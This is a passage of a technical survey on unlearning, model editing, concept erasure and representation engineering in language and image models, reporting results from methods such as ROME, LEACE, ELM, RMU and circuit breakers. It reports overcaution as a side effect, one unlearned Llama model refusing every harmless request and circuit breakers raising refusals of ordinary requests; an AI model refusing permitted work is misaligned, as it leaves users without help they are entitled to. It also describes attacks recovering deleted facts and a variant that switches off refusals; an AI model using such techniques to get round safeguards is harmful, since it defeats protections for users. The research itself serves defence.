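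In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how changes spread through linked facts. They arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies, from broad concepts to particular details. Then they changed facts in 13 models using AlphaEdit or an unlearning method called ReLearn, and asked about each fact directly, in reverse or through several steps.

In open-ended answers, Luo and colleagues found unwanted changes to related facts in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning. The old knowledge persisted more often after unlearning, in 35% of cases compared with 20% after editing. Edited models contradicted themselves in 30% of cases, compared with 12% for unlearned models. For instance, a model might give different dates for the discovery of the DNA double helix in different contexts. After either method, models could still answer reversed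 questions in ways that conflicted with the update.

There are two reasons to treat this contrast with caution. First, ReLearn in this experiment taught the model a new fact in place of the old one, so it was closer to editing than to data deletion. Second, Luo and colleagues estimated how far each change spread from the share of multi-step questions the model answered correctly. They counted wrong answers after an edit as spreading too far, but right answers after unlearning as not spreading far enough, so a model that got half of the questions right would suggest opposite faults in the two methods. The counts from open-ended answers also support the contrast and don't have this problem, but they describe only the methods tested.

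### From correcting facts to deleting them

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, adapted model editing to delete facts. They argued that editing suits sensitive information better than unlearning does, because the problem is what the model outputs when asked a harmless question, regardless of which training example it learned the answer from. Changing the weights should also protect open-weight models, whose users can inspect the activations.

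Patil and colleagues replaced true answers in GPT-J with the meaningless word "dummy", which worked better as a replacement than "I don't know". The edits succeeded by the usual standards. The new answer's probability rose by more than 90% of the possible increase, and accuracy on random other facts fell by less than 1%.

They then ran recovery tests. They counted an attack as successful if the deleted answer was among 20 candidates extracted from the model, reasoning that a phone number on a short list is hardly private because someone can try them all. For facts that ROME had deleted, attacks that read the model's intermediate activations recovered up to 38%, and attacks that only rephrased the question recovered up to 29%. MEMIT did worse, and on a second dataset, zsRE, one attack recovered 89% of the facts MEMIT had deleted.

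Some of these recoveries may be good guesses. If the answer is a country or a language, 20 candidates could well include the right one even if the model had never learned the fact, and the reported rates do not correct for guessing. Still, the tests revealed a weakness that the standard editing measures had not detected.

One defence that Patil and colleagues tried edits the model so that no answer stands out in the intermediate layers either. With ROME, it cut the success rate of attacks on activations from 38% to 2.4%, but rephrased questions still recovered 28% of the facts. Including rewordings in the edit protected the model only against those exact rewordings. More aggressive edits reduced the leak but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 28 points.

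### "I don't know" as the new answer

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats unlearning as an edit whose new answer is "I don't know". Li and colleagues reason that chat models normally give this answer when asked about things outside their training data, so a model that has unlearned something should do the same. The study appeared at the AAAI conference in March 2026.

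Data deletion does not always require a model to decline to answer. For example, a crop-pest model that declined to answer a question about what the pest eats would be further from the retrained reference, which still contains the information about barley.

Li and colleagues compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference but not NPO. For pretrained knowledge, they used 217 questions about real people and places from TOFU, with 40 to forget. For fine-tuned knowledge, they trained the models on 400 questions about invented contracts and then made them forget 20. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's reply, so a good method gets a low score on the forget set and a high one on the retain set. These are results for Llama 2 7B:

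| Method | Pretrained: forget set | Pretrained: retain set | Fine-tuned: forget set | Fine-tuned: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

On pretrained facts, where the model initially scored 0.82, AlphaEdit made it forget far more than either unlearning method did and preserved more of the rest. On the contracts, where the model initially scored 1.0, AlphaEdit made it forget the 20 targets but also destroyed most of what it knew about the others. When Li and colleagues doubled the forget set to 40, AlphaEdit's retain score fell to 0.01. They suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editing methods are designed for pretrained knowledge.

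Even the advantage on pretrained facts depends on the model. On Mistral 7B, gradient difference had a forget score of zero and a retain score of 0.52, while AlphaEdit had a forget score of 0.26 and a retain score of 0.66. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the forget score was still 0.52 after AlphaEdit and 0.37 after WISE, though gradient difference removed almost nothing and left it at 0.97.

ROME and MEMIT initially ruined the models, because so many edits in a row changed the weights too much. Li and colleagues remedied this by joining five questions into one and editing that, which reduced the number of edits from 80 to 16. The remedy depends on every forgotten question having the same answer, so it doesn't work for ordinary editing. On a combined scale where 2 is perfect and 1 means either no forgetting or a useless model, MEMIT then scored 1.63, about the same as AlphaEdit and slightly above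 gradient difference at 1.60.

Li and colleagues tested recovery only by rephrasing the questions. This raised AlphaEdit's forget score on Llama 2 from 0.08 to 0.14 and WISE's from 0.28 to 0.46. They did not look for the answers in the activations or test whether further training would bring them back. Their results therefore support using editing to make a model decline to answer, but leave open whether it removes the knowledge.

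### Does the old answer survive?

Overwriting an answer leaves the old knowledge in place, which is a problem when the purpose is deletion. For ordinary corrections, the developer may want the old knowledge to remain. A model that learns the name of a company's new chief executive, for example, should still be able to say who had the job before.

Patil and colleagues tested this directly by overwriting true answers with false ones. With ROME on CounterFact, the edited model reliably gave the false answer, yet attacks on its activations recovered the true one in more than 99% of cases, too often to be lucky guesses. When the replacement was the word "dummy", the same attacks recovered only about 37%. Rephrased questions recovered 20% after a false answer and 29% after "dummy". Compared with "dummy", then, a false answer hid the truth better from people who could only ask questions, but much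 worse from people who could look inside the model. The pattern is less clear on zsRE, where attacks on activations recovered between 21% and 45% of the answers overwritten with ROME and between 81% and 90% of those overwritten with MEMIT.

The objection is therefore largely right about overwriting as developers usually do it. It is true of WISE by design, because the method writes its edits into a side memory and keeps the original weights. A different edit might still remove a fact. The defence that cut recovery from activations to 2.4% was also an edit made with ROME, but it targeted the intermediate layers as well as the final answer. But more than a quarter of the facts still came out when someone rephrased the question, so even that edit had not removed them.

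## Concept erasure: making a concept impossible to read out or generate

Researchers use the name "concept erasure" for two goals. The first, which comes from work on bias, is to change a model's activations so that no classifier of a given kind can recover a concept, such as a job applicant's gender, from them. The second, which comes from work on image generation, is to stop a model from generating a concept. For example, a developer may want an image model to stop producing images in the style of Van Gogh, or a language model to stop giving correct information about Harry Potter.

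To make the crop pest unreadable, the developer would change the model's activations until a classifier couldn't tell from them whether a text was about the pest. The model might still know that the pest eats barley. To stop the model from generating the concept, the developer would have to remove everything the model can correctly say about the pest, whether it learned this from the 10 documents in the removal request or from the other 40. Neither goal requires the model to match the retrained reference.

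### A direction for gender

The work on bias began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Similar words get similar lists, and the differences between lists also carry meaning. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic, applied to a popular embedding trained on Google News, reproduces stereotypes such as the analogy in its title.

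They computed the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. If $g$ is this direction, with length one, and $w$ is the list for a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", their method replaces $w$ with

$$w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

and rescales the result to its original length. Words that have a gender by definition, such as "brother", keep it. A second step makes every neutral word equally close to both members of pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather". Before the change, most of a panel of ten crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotypes. Afterwards the figure was 6%, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of quality.

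Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this mostly hid the bias. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They had an algorithm sort the debiased versions of the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding into two groups, without gender labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words also identified the former bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, compared with 98% before debiasing. A hiring system could therefore still learn to prefer men from words associated with men.

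Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations themselves. For instance, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". But some associations between words linked to the same gender are legitimate, and the researchers had no accepted measure of how much of their similarity was due to gender.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-picked word pairs with directions learned from data. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender from a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. INLP then removes the direction given by the weights, which makes that classifier useless, and repeats the process with a new classifier trained on what remains. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance. A small neural network still got 85% right,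 as the researchers expected, because INLP guards only against linear classifiers.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that removing one direction, the difference between the average male and average female word vectors, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the embedding less. Ravfogel and colleagues had concluded that gender was spread over dozens or even hundreds of directions.

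### Linear guardedness

*LEACE* (2023) contains a proof of why the averages matter so much. Let $X$ be the representation, meaning a word's embedding or a layer's activations, and let $Z$ be the concept. $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if no linear predictor $b + Wx$ achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. A constant prediction gives everyone the same answer, such as the share of women in the data. The convex losses include squared error and the loss that developers normally use to train classifiers. The theorem is that $X$ linearly guards $Z$ exactly when every group has the same mean:

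$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every group } i$$

A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean. If the loss is convex, giving everyone in the group that average output does at least as well on average as varying the output within the group. When all the groups have the same mean, everyone gets the same output, so the best constant predictor does at least as well as any linear one. Conversely, if the means differ, adjusting the best constant predictor slightly in the direction of the difference reduces the ordinary classification loss.

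Suppose a model represents four job applicants by two numbers each:

| Applicant | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Second woman | (3, −2) | (2, −2) |
| First man | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Second man | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |

Before erasure, the women's mean is (3, 0) and the men's is (1, 0), so checking whether the first number is above 2 identifies everyone correctly. Erasure sets the first number to 2 for all four people, which makes both means (2, 0). A linear predictor then trained to output 1 for women and 0 for men can do no better than output 0.5 for everyone. If its output rose with the second number, it would be closer to 1 for the first woman but further from 1 for the second.

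A non-linear classifier can identify all four applicants correctly by squaring the second number, which gives 4 for both women and 1 for both men. Even a plain cut-off does better than chance, since calling an applicant a woman if the second number is above 1.5 gets three of the four right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss.

LEACE, the method that gives the paper its name, would make exactly this change to the four applicants. Its general formula is

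$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear changes that guard the concept, this one moves the data the least, measured by mean squared distance. To erase 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a layer of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas INLP removed 360 and classifiers still did better than guessing.

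### What the proof says about a model's behaviour

The proof guarantees that any linear predictor will give all groups the same average score on the data used to fit the eraser. A single linear classifier therefore can't favour one group on average in those data if nothing else follows the erased layer. The guarantee may not hold on new data, and it doesn't make the classifier fair.

The LEACE researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose back to 0.158.

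Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that a dataset can be guarded as a whole while a classifier can still tell male nurses from female ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is often unavoidable. They consider a hospital that shares numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without. Let $m_1$ be the mean representation of patients with a collapsed lung and $m_0$ the mean of the others. If the tube makes no difference to the mean within either diagnosis, then the overall means of patients with and without a tube differ by

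$$(0.8 - 0.2)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

This is zero only if $m_1 = m_0$, in which case a linear predictor can't learn the diagnosis from the representation either. The hospital therefore can't hide the tube both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis. In real X-ray data, He and colleagues could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis after applying LEACE. Their own variant instead equalises the means within each diagnosis, so the diagnosis can still be a clue to the tube.

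The guarantee is weaker still for what a language model can do, since the layers after the erased one are not linear and may use information that a linear predictor misses. The LEACE paper reports an experiment that erased parts of speech from every layer in turn. LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, then needed 1.73 bits to predict each byte of text, up from 0.69, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Linear erasure can therefore damage what a model does, but it took an experiment to show this, and parts of speech are much broader than most concepts a developer would want to erase. The paper also suggests that no practical method can protect a concept against every non-linear classifier without ruining the representation, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the information in encrypted form.

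The proof also covers only the label that someone chose to erase. Erasing the label "this text is about the crop pest" would not show whether the model still knows that farmers use vinegar.

### Turning an image model away from a prompt

Image models made generation a direct concern, because people could ask them for nude pictures or imitations of living artists. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and repeatedly predicting which part to remove. It can make this prediction with a text prompt or an empty one, and the difference between the two predictions points towards what the prompt describes.

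Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this difference in reverse. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, give its training target as

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big]$$

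Here $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt for the unwanted concept, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ is the original model's prediction and $\epsilon_{\theta}$ is the new model's. If one number in the original model's prediction is 5 for "Van Gogh" and 2 for the empty prompt, and $\eta$ is 1, the new model learns to predict 2 − (5 − 2) = −1 for "Van Gogh", so the prompt now shifts the prediction away from the style by as much as it used to shift it towards the style.

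The formula specifies only what the model should do when the prompt names the concept. A model could meet the target by losing the connection between the words "Van Gogh" and the style, while the layers that can paint the swirling skies stay much the same. Some later methods add training against adversarial prompts, which suggests that the basic target doesn't block every way of producing the image. Passing a test with adversarial prompts shows that those particular prompts no longer work, but the model may still be able to make the image.

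Kim and colleagues argue that pushing "nudity" towards the empty prompt also damages the model's images of people in general, because the empty prompt contains no information about what should replace the nudity. Their method instead edits each unwanted picture into an acceptable one, for example by adding clothes, and trains the model to move from the original to the edited version.

### A language model as its own classifier

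Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted the idea behind ESD to text. The NeurIPS conference published the work in 2025. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), needs no separate classifier to decide which text shows knowledge of the concept. It compares the model's own predictions under two introductions, one presenting the text as the work of an expert on the concept ($c_-$) and the other as the work of a novice ($c_+$). For each next token $x_t$, the target is

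$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t) \propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+)}{P(x_t \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where every probability also depends on the preceding text. Take the question of what Harry Potter's owl is called, with made-up numbers. Suppose the model gives "Hedwig" a probability of 0.8 normally, 0.9 as an expert and 0.3 as a novice, and all other names share the rest. With $\eta$ set to 1, "Hedwig" gets 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.27 and the other names get 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.16 and 0.84, so the target makes the right answer less likely than even the novice did.

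ELM then fine-tunes small additions to the model's early layers so that the model's predictions match this target on texts about the concept. A second loss term keeps predictions on other texts unchanged, and for small models a third trains the model to keep writing fluently after a question about the concept.

The researchers tested ELM on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 71.3% to 32.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 63.7% to 61.6%. RMU, an earlier method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, reduced biology accuracy less, to 46.2%, and MMLU accuracy more, to 56.5%. Harry Potter was harder to erase, with Llama 2 7B Chat still answering 38.3% of questions about the books correctly, down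 from 66.4%.

A model trained to write like a novice could still have an expert's knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues therefore also trained linear classifiers to read the right WMDP answers from the activations of another model, Zephyr 7B. The classifiers did little better than chance at every layer. LEACE is designed to pass this same kind of check, which misses information encoded non-linearly. The researchers warn that a model could retain harmful knowledge that their measures don't detect.

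### Editing the directions that encode a concept

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method intended to erase a concept directly from a model's weights. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to its layer's output whenever it is active. That list may mix several concepts, so PISCES first breaks it down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe a layer's outputs as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

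To find the features for Harry Potter, PISCES checks which tokens each feature makes more or less likely. A feature that mainly affects tokens related to the books is a candidate, and a person reviews the selection. PISCES then finds the neurons whose lists contain a lot of these features. It changes the features' coefficients from positive to negative, converts the result back into an ordinary list, and writes that list into the model's weights.

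The researchers erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from two models. They then asked open questions about each concept and about similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* in the case of Harry Potter. For a relearning test, they fine-tuned the edited models on texts about the concept, after filtering out any that contained the answers to the test questions. All scores are percentages of the original model's accuracy:

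| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar topics | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B: MEMIT | 16 | 38 | 52 |
| Gemma 2 2B: ELM | 15 | 54 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 2B: RMU | 22 | 77 | 79 |
| Gemma 2 2B: PISCES | 14 | 84 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: MEMIT | 25 | 59 | 101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: ELM | 21 | 71 | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: RMU | 8 | 87 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: PISCES | 8 | 88 | 65 |

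Before relearning, PISCES erased the concept barely better than the best alternative, and the differences were well within the margin of error. It preserved similar topics better in Gemma, but was about equal to RMU in Llama. It also depends on the autoencoder having found suitable features. It worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, avoid searching for features by assigning a concept to a known direction during training, so that they can delete it later, but they have shown this only in tiny networks that reproduce colours.

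The methods differed much more in how well they resisted relearning. Llama regained essentially all its knowledge after ELM, although the fine-tuning texts did not contain the answers. This suggests that ELM had left the knowledge in the model and made it hard to reach. After PISCES, Llama regained about two-thirds of its original accuracy. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES, but it had destroyed most of the model's knowledge of similar topics.

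Even PISCES may work partly by suppression. Setting a feature's coefficient to zero would remove a neuron's contribution to the concept, but a negative coefficient reverses that contribution. This could cancel out knowledge that other parts of the model still supply, including the attention layers, which PISCES does not edit.

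## Representation engineering: changing internal activations

In representation engineering, a developer looks for a pattern of activations that accompanies a concept, such as honesty, and then monitors or changes that pattern. Zou, Phan and colleagues named the field in *Representation Engineering* (2023) and divided the work into reading and control. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), uses the same division.

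To apply this to the crop pest, the developer would find how the activations for texts about the pest differ from those for other texts and cancel the difference while the model runs. The intervention would have worked if the model could no longer output the fact that the pest eats barley, even though its weights would be unchanged. Zou and colleagues also showed how to train such changes into the weights. In 2024, some of the researchers who did this called the result unlearning, which is a stronger claim.

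### Reading a concept and changing it

To find a direction for truthfulness, Zou and colleagues gave a model questions with true and false answers, asked how truthful each answer was, and recorded the activations at the last token. They then computed the direction along which the differences between pairs of recordings varied most. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. The dot product of this direction and a new text's activations gives a truthfulness score.

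On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2 70B Chat's most probable answer was right 29.9% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest truthfulness score, computed from the model's activations, raised this to as much as 69.8%. A model's activations can therefore be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when its output is wrong, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

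A direction might correlate with a concept without affecting the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend changing the activations along the direction and checking whether the behaviour changes. The simplest change is to add the direction to the activations or subtract it. Another is to remove the component of the activations along the direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with gender in word embeddings.

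### A steering vector in small numbers

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a layer's activations to change what the model does. A common way to compute one is to take a difference of means. As *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) defines it, the steering vector is

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

where $\mu_{+}$ is the layer's average activations over texts that show the concept, and $\mu_{-}$ is the average over texts that do not.

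Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. Two texts about the pest give (5, 1) and (3, 3), with a mean of (4, 2). Two texts about other farming topics give (1, 1) and (1, 3), with a mean of (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference, (3, 0). If a new text about the pest gives (4, 5), subtracting the vector leaves (1, 5), and the first number now matches the texts about other farming topics. But a fixed vector shifts every text by the same amount, whether or not the text is about the pest, so a text about tractors that gives (1, 4) becomes (−2, 4), which is unlike any of the original texts.

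Activation Addition computes its steering vector from a single pair of prompts, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced the second method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They paired prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so most of what was unrelated to the behaviour cancelled out. They then added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

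In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding a hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Sycophancy was harder to control, since both adding and subtracting its vector slightly lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60 and 0.56 respectively. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, hardly changed, but large multiples of a vector made the model's writing worse.

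### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used representation engineering more ambitiously, to make a model lose knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They needed to measure such knowledge, but publishing a test made of real weapons instructions would have been dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* therefore presented a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

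Academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of developing a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. They then wrote questions about knowledge close to what the attacker would need, such as earlier research that a dangerous project would build on, or one component of a larger attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team removed any questions that experts considered sensitive and had lawyers check the rest against US export rules. The final set contains 3,668 four-choice questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry) and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

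Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. To check that the public questions were a good substitute, they tested one model on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Its accuracy was similar on both sets, before and after unlearning. But inferring a lack of knowledge from a low score assumes that the model can still use whatever it knows when it answers, and the method they published with the test makes this doubtful.

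### RMU: one destination for all hazardous text

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a model so that hazardous text produces useless activations. For biology, the forget set consisted of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and for cybersecurity it consisted of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The questions themselves were not in it, because the aim was to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. The loss is

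$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in K}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $F$ is the forget set, $K$ is the retain set and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in a text. $M(t)$ stands for the activations at one chosen layer for token $t$, and $M_0(t)$ for what the original model would produce there. The vector $u$ has length one and a random direction, which the developer draws once and then keeps. The number $c$ sets how long the target is. The first term is smallest when every token of every hazardous text produces the same list of numbers, $c\,u$. The second is smallest when ordinary text produces the same activations as before, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts.

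An earlier version of the method steered the model's activations on hazardous text towards those typical of a novice, much as ELM later trained a model to predict text as a novice would. Li and colleagues then found that the direction made no difference to the result, so they replaced it with a random one. The method worked because it made the activation vectors much longer, which made them hard for later layers to process.

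These were the original scores, in percent, on models that are now several generations old. Guessing gives 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr 7B with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi 34B with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 |

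The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but the damage was more serious in subjects close to the target. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. Its college biology score fell only five points. Using general Wikipedia articles as the retain text does little to help RMU separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology. The team had also collected retain texts closer to each subject, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because training on them taught the model some of what it was supposed to forget.

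The researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. Zephyr's chemistry score was 45.8% before and after unlearning. Researchers still use the WMDP test and the RMU method. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) measured a new unlearning method on WMDP and compared it with RMU.

### Circuit breakers: away from where the text was

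Three months after RMU, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) presented a closely related method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They wanted to stop a chatbot in the middle of a harmful reply, even if an attacker had already got past its refusals. Many different prompts can lead to the same harmful reply, so they targeted the model's activations as it writes one. Where a model already refused well, they trained on harmful replies without the requests that would have prompted them. The retain set contained ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals.

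They call the training method representation rerouting. At step $s$ out of $S$, its loss is

$$L_{RR} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{s}{2S}\right)\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(M_0(x), M(x))\big) + \alpha\,\frac{s}{2S}\,\lVert M_0(z) - M(z) \rVert$$

where $x$ is a harmful reply, $z$ is a text from the retain set and $\alpha$ is a constant. The cosine is 1 if the original and the new activations point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the model gains nothing by going past a right angle. At the start of training all the weight is on the first term, and by the end the two terms count equally.

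The two methods' retain terms differ only in that RMU squares the distance. Their first terms differ more. Suppose RMU's target $c\,u$ is (6, 8), and two hazardous texts originally give activations (3, 1) and (1, −2). RMU pulls both towards (6, 8), which erases the difference between them and makes both several times larger in magnitude. Representation rerouting could move (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and (1, −2) to (2, 1). Each new activation is at right angles to the original, but the two still differ from each other, and the loss doesn't specify a length or a destination for them.

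| | RMU | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as | Unlearning | A defence against harmful output |
| Text to disrupt | Papers and code on hazardous subjects | Harmful replies |
| Target activations | One fixed vector for every text | Anything at right angles to the text's own original activations |
| Length of activations | Set by $c$ | Left free |
| Balance between the two terms | Constant | Shifts towards the retain term |

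In practice, the methods are more similar than their formulas suggest. Circuit breaking, like RMU, often made the activations much longer, although nothing in its loss rewards this. Zou and colleagues describe their methods as an extension of RMU, but training failed to converge when they tried RMU's loss on their data. Other researchers ignore the difference in labels. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), for example, lists representation rerouting as one of eight unlearning techniques.

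However, the two teams measured success differently. Zou and colleagues counted how often the model complied with harmful requests, mostly under attack. For Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability, but the model refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. (A month later, Schwinn (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the robustness claims might be too high.) These tests did not measure whether the model still had the knowledge needed to answer the harmful requests.

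Zou and colleagues also tested a simple classifier that only read an unmodified model's activations and stopped the reply if they looked harmful. On a smaller set of attacks, this reduced Llama 3's compliance from 32.6% to 9.0%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The classifier achieved much of the same effect without removing any knowledge, but the comparison may overstate its effectiveness because the attackers didn't know it was there.

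### Why a random target works, and what other targets do

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argued that pushing activations towards a random vector, as RMU does, makes the model less confident about each next token, so it produces wrong answers or nonsense. The paper also found that RMU works less well when applied to middle or later layers.

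In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the target isn't random. They replaced RMU's random vector with the direction of a concept, such as truthfulness, and trained the model to add a large amount of it to the activations for hazardous text. WMDP scores fell about as far as with a random target. But the models also changed in ways that had nothing to do with weapons:

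| Model and concept | Side behaviour measured | Original | Random target | Concept target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Zephyr 7B, naming capitals | Capitals named without being asked to | 24.6% | 11.2% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal | Harmless requests refused | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |

The Llama model in the last row refused every harmless request in the test, which multiple-choice scores don't detect. By those usual measures, it would look like a success, because its average WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 31.8% and its MMLU score only from 63.8% to 62.5%. A variant that removed the refusal direction instead of adding it reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama refused from 98.1% to 1.9%. A developer who used this variant to unlearn biology could accidentally switch off another safeguard.

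A random vector has few such effects because it is unlikely to resemble any particular concept. A bound proved by Dang and colleagues implies that, in a layer that produces 4,096 numbers, a random direction and a given concept overlap by less than 0.05 at least 98.8% of the time.

They also found that the random vector has to stay the same throughout training. When they drew a new one at every step, the updates cancelled out and Zephyr's WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas a fixed vector lowered it to 26.5%. In the circuit-breaker experiments, new vectors at every step did work, but only when all their entries were positive. Such vectors point in roughly the same direction, so their updates would mostly add up. Training failed with vectors centred on zero, which have no shared direction. Both results suggest that the method has to push activations in a consistent direction,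 though almost any direction will do.

### Steering during use, offered as unlearning

In 2026, Dang and colleagues tried adding their concept vectors while the model ran, instead of using training to shift activations in a consistent direction. This changed how truthful the answers were but did not produce unlearning. As they made the vector stronger, WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. The vector affected every question, just as the pest vector also shifted the text about tractors.

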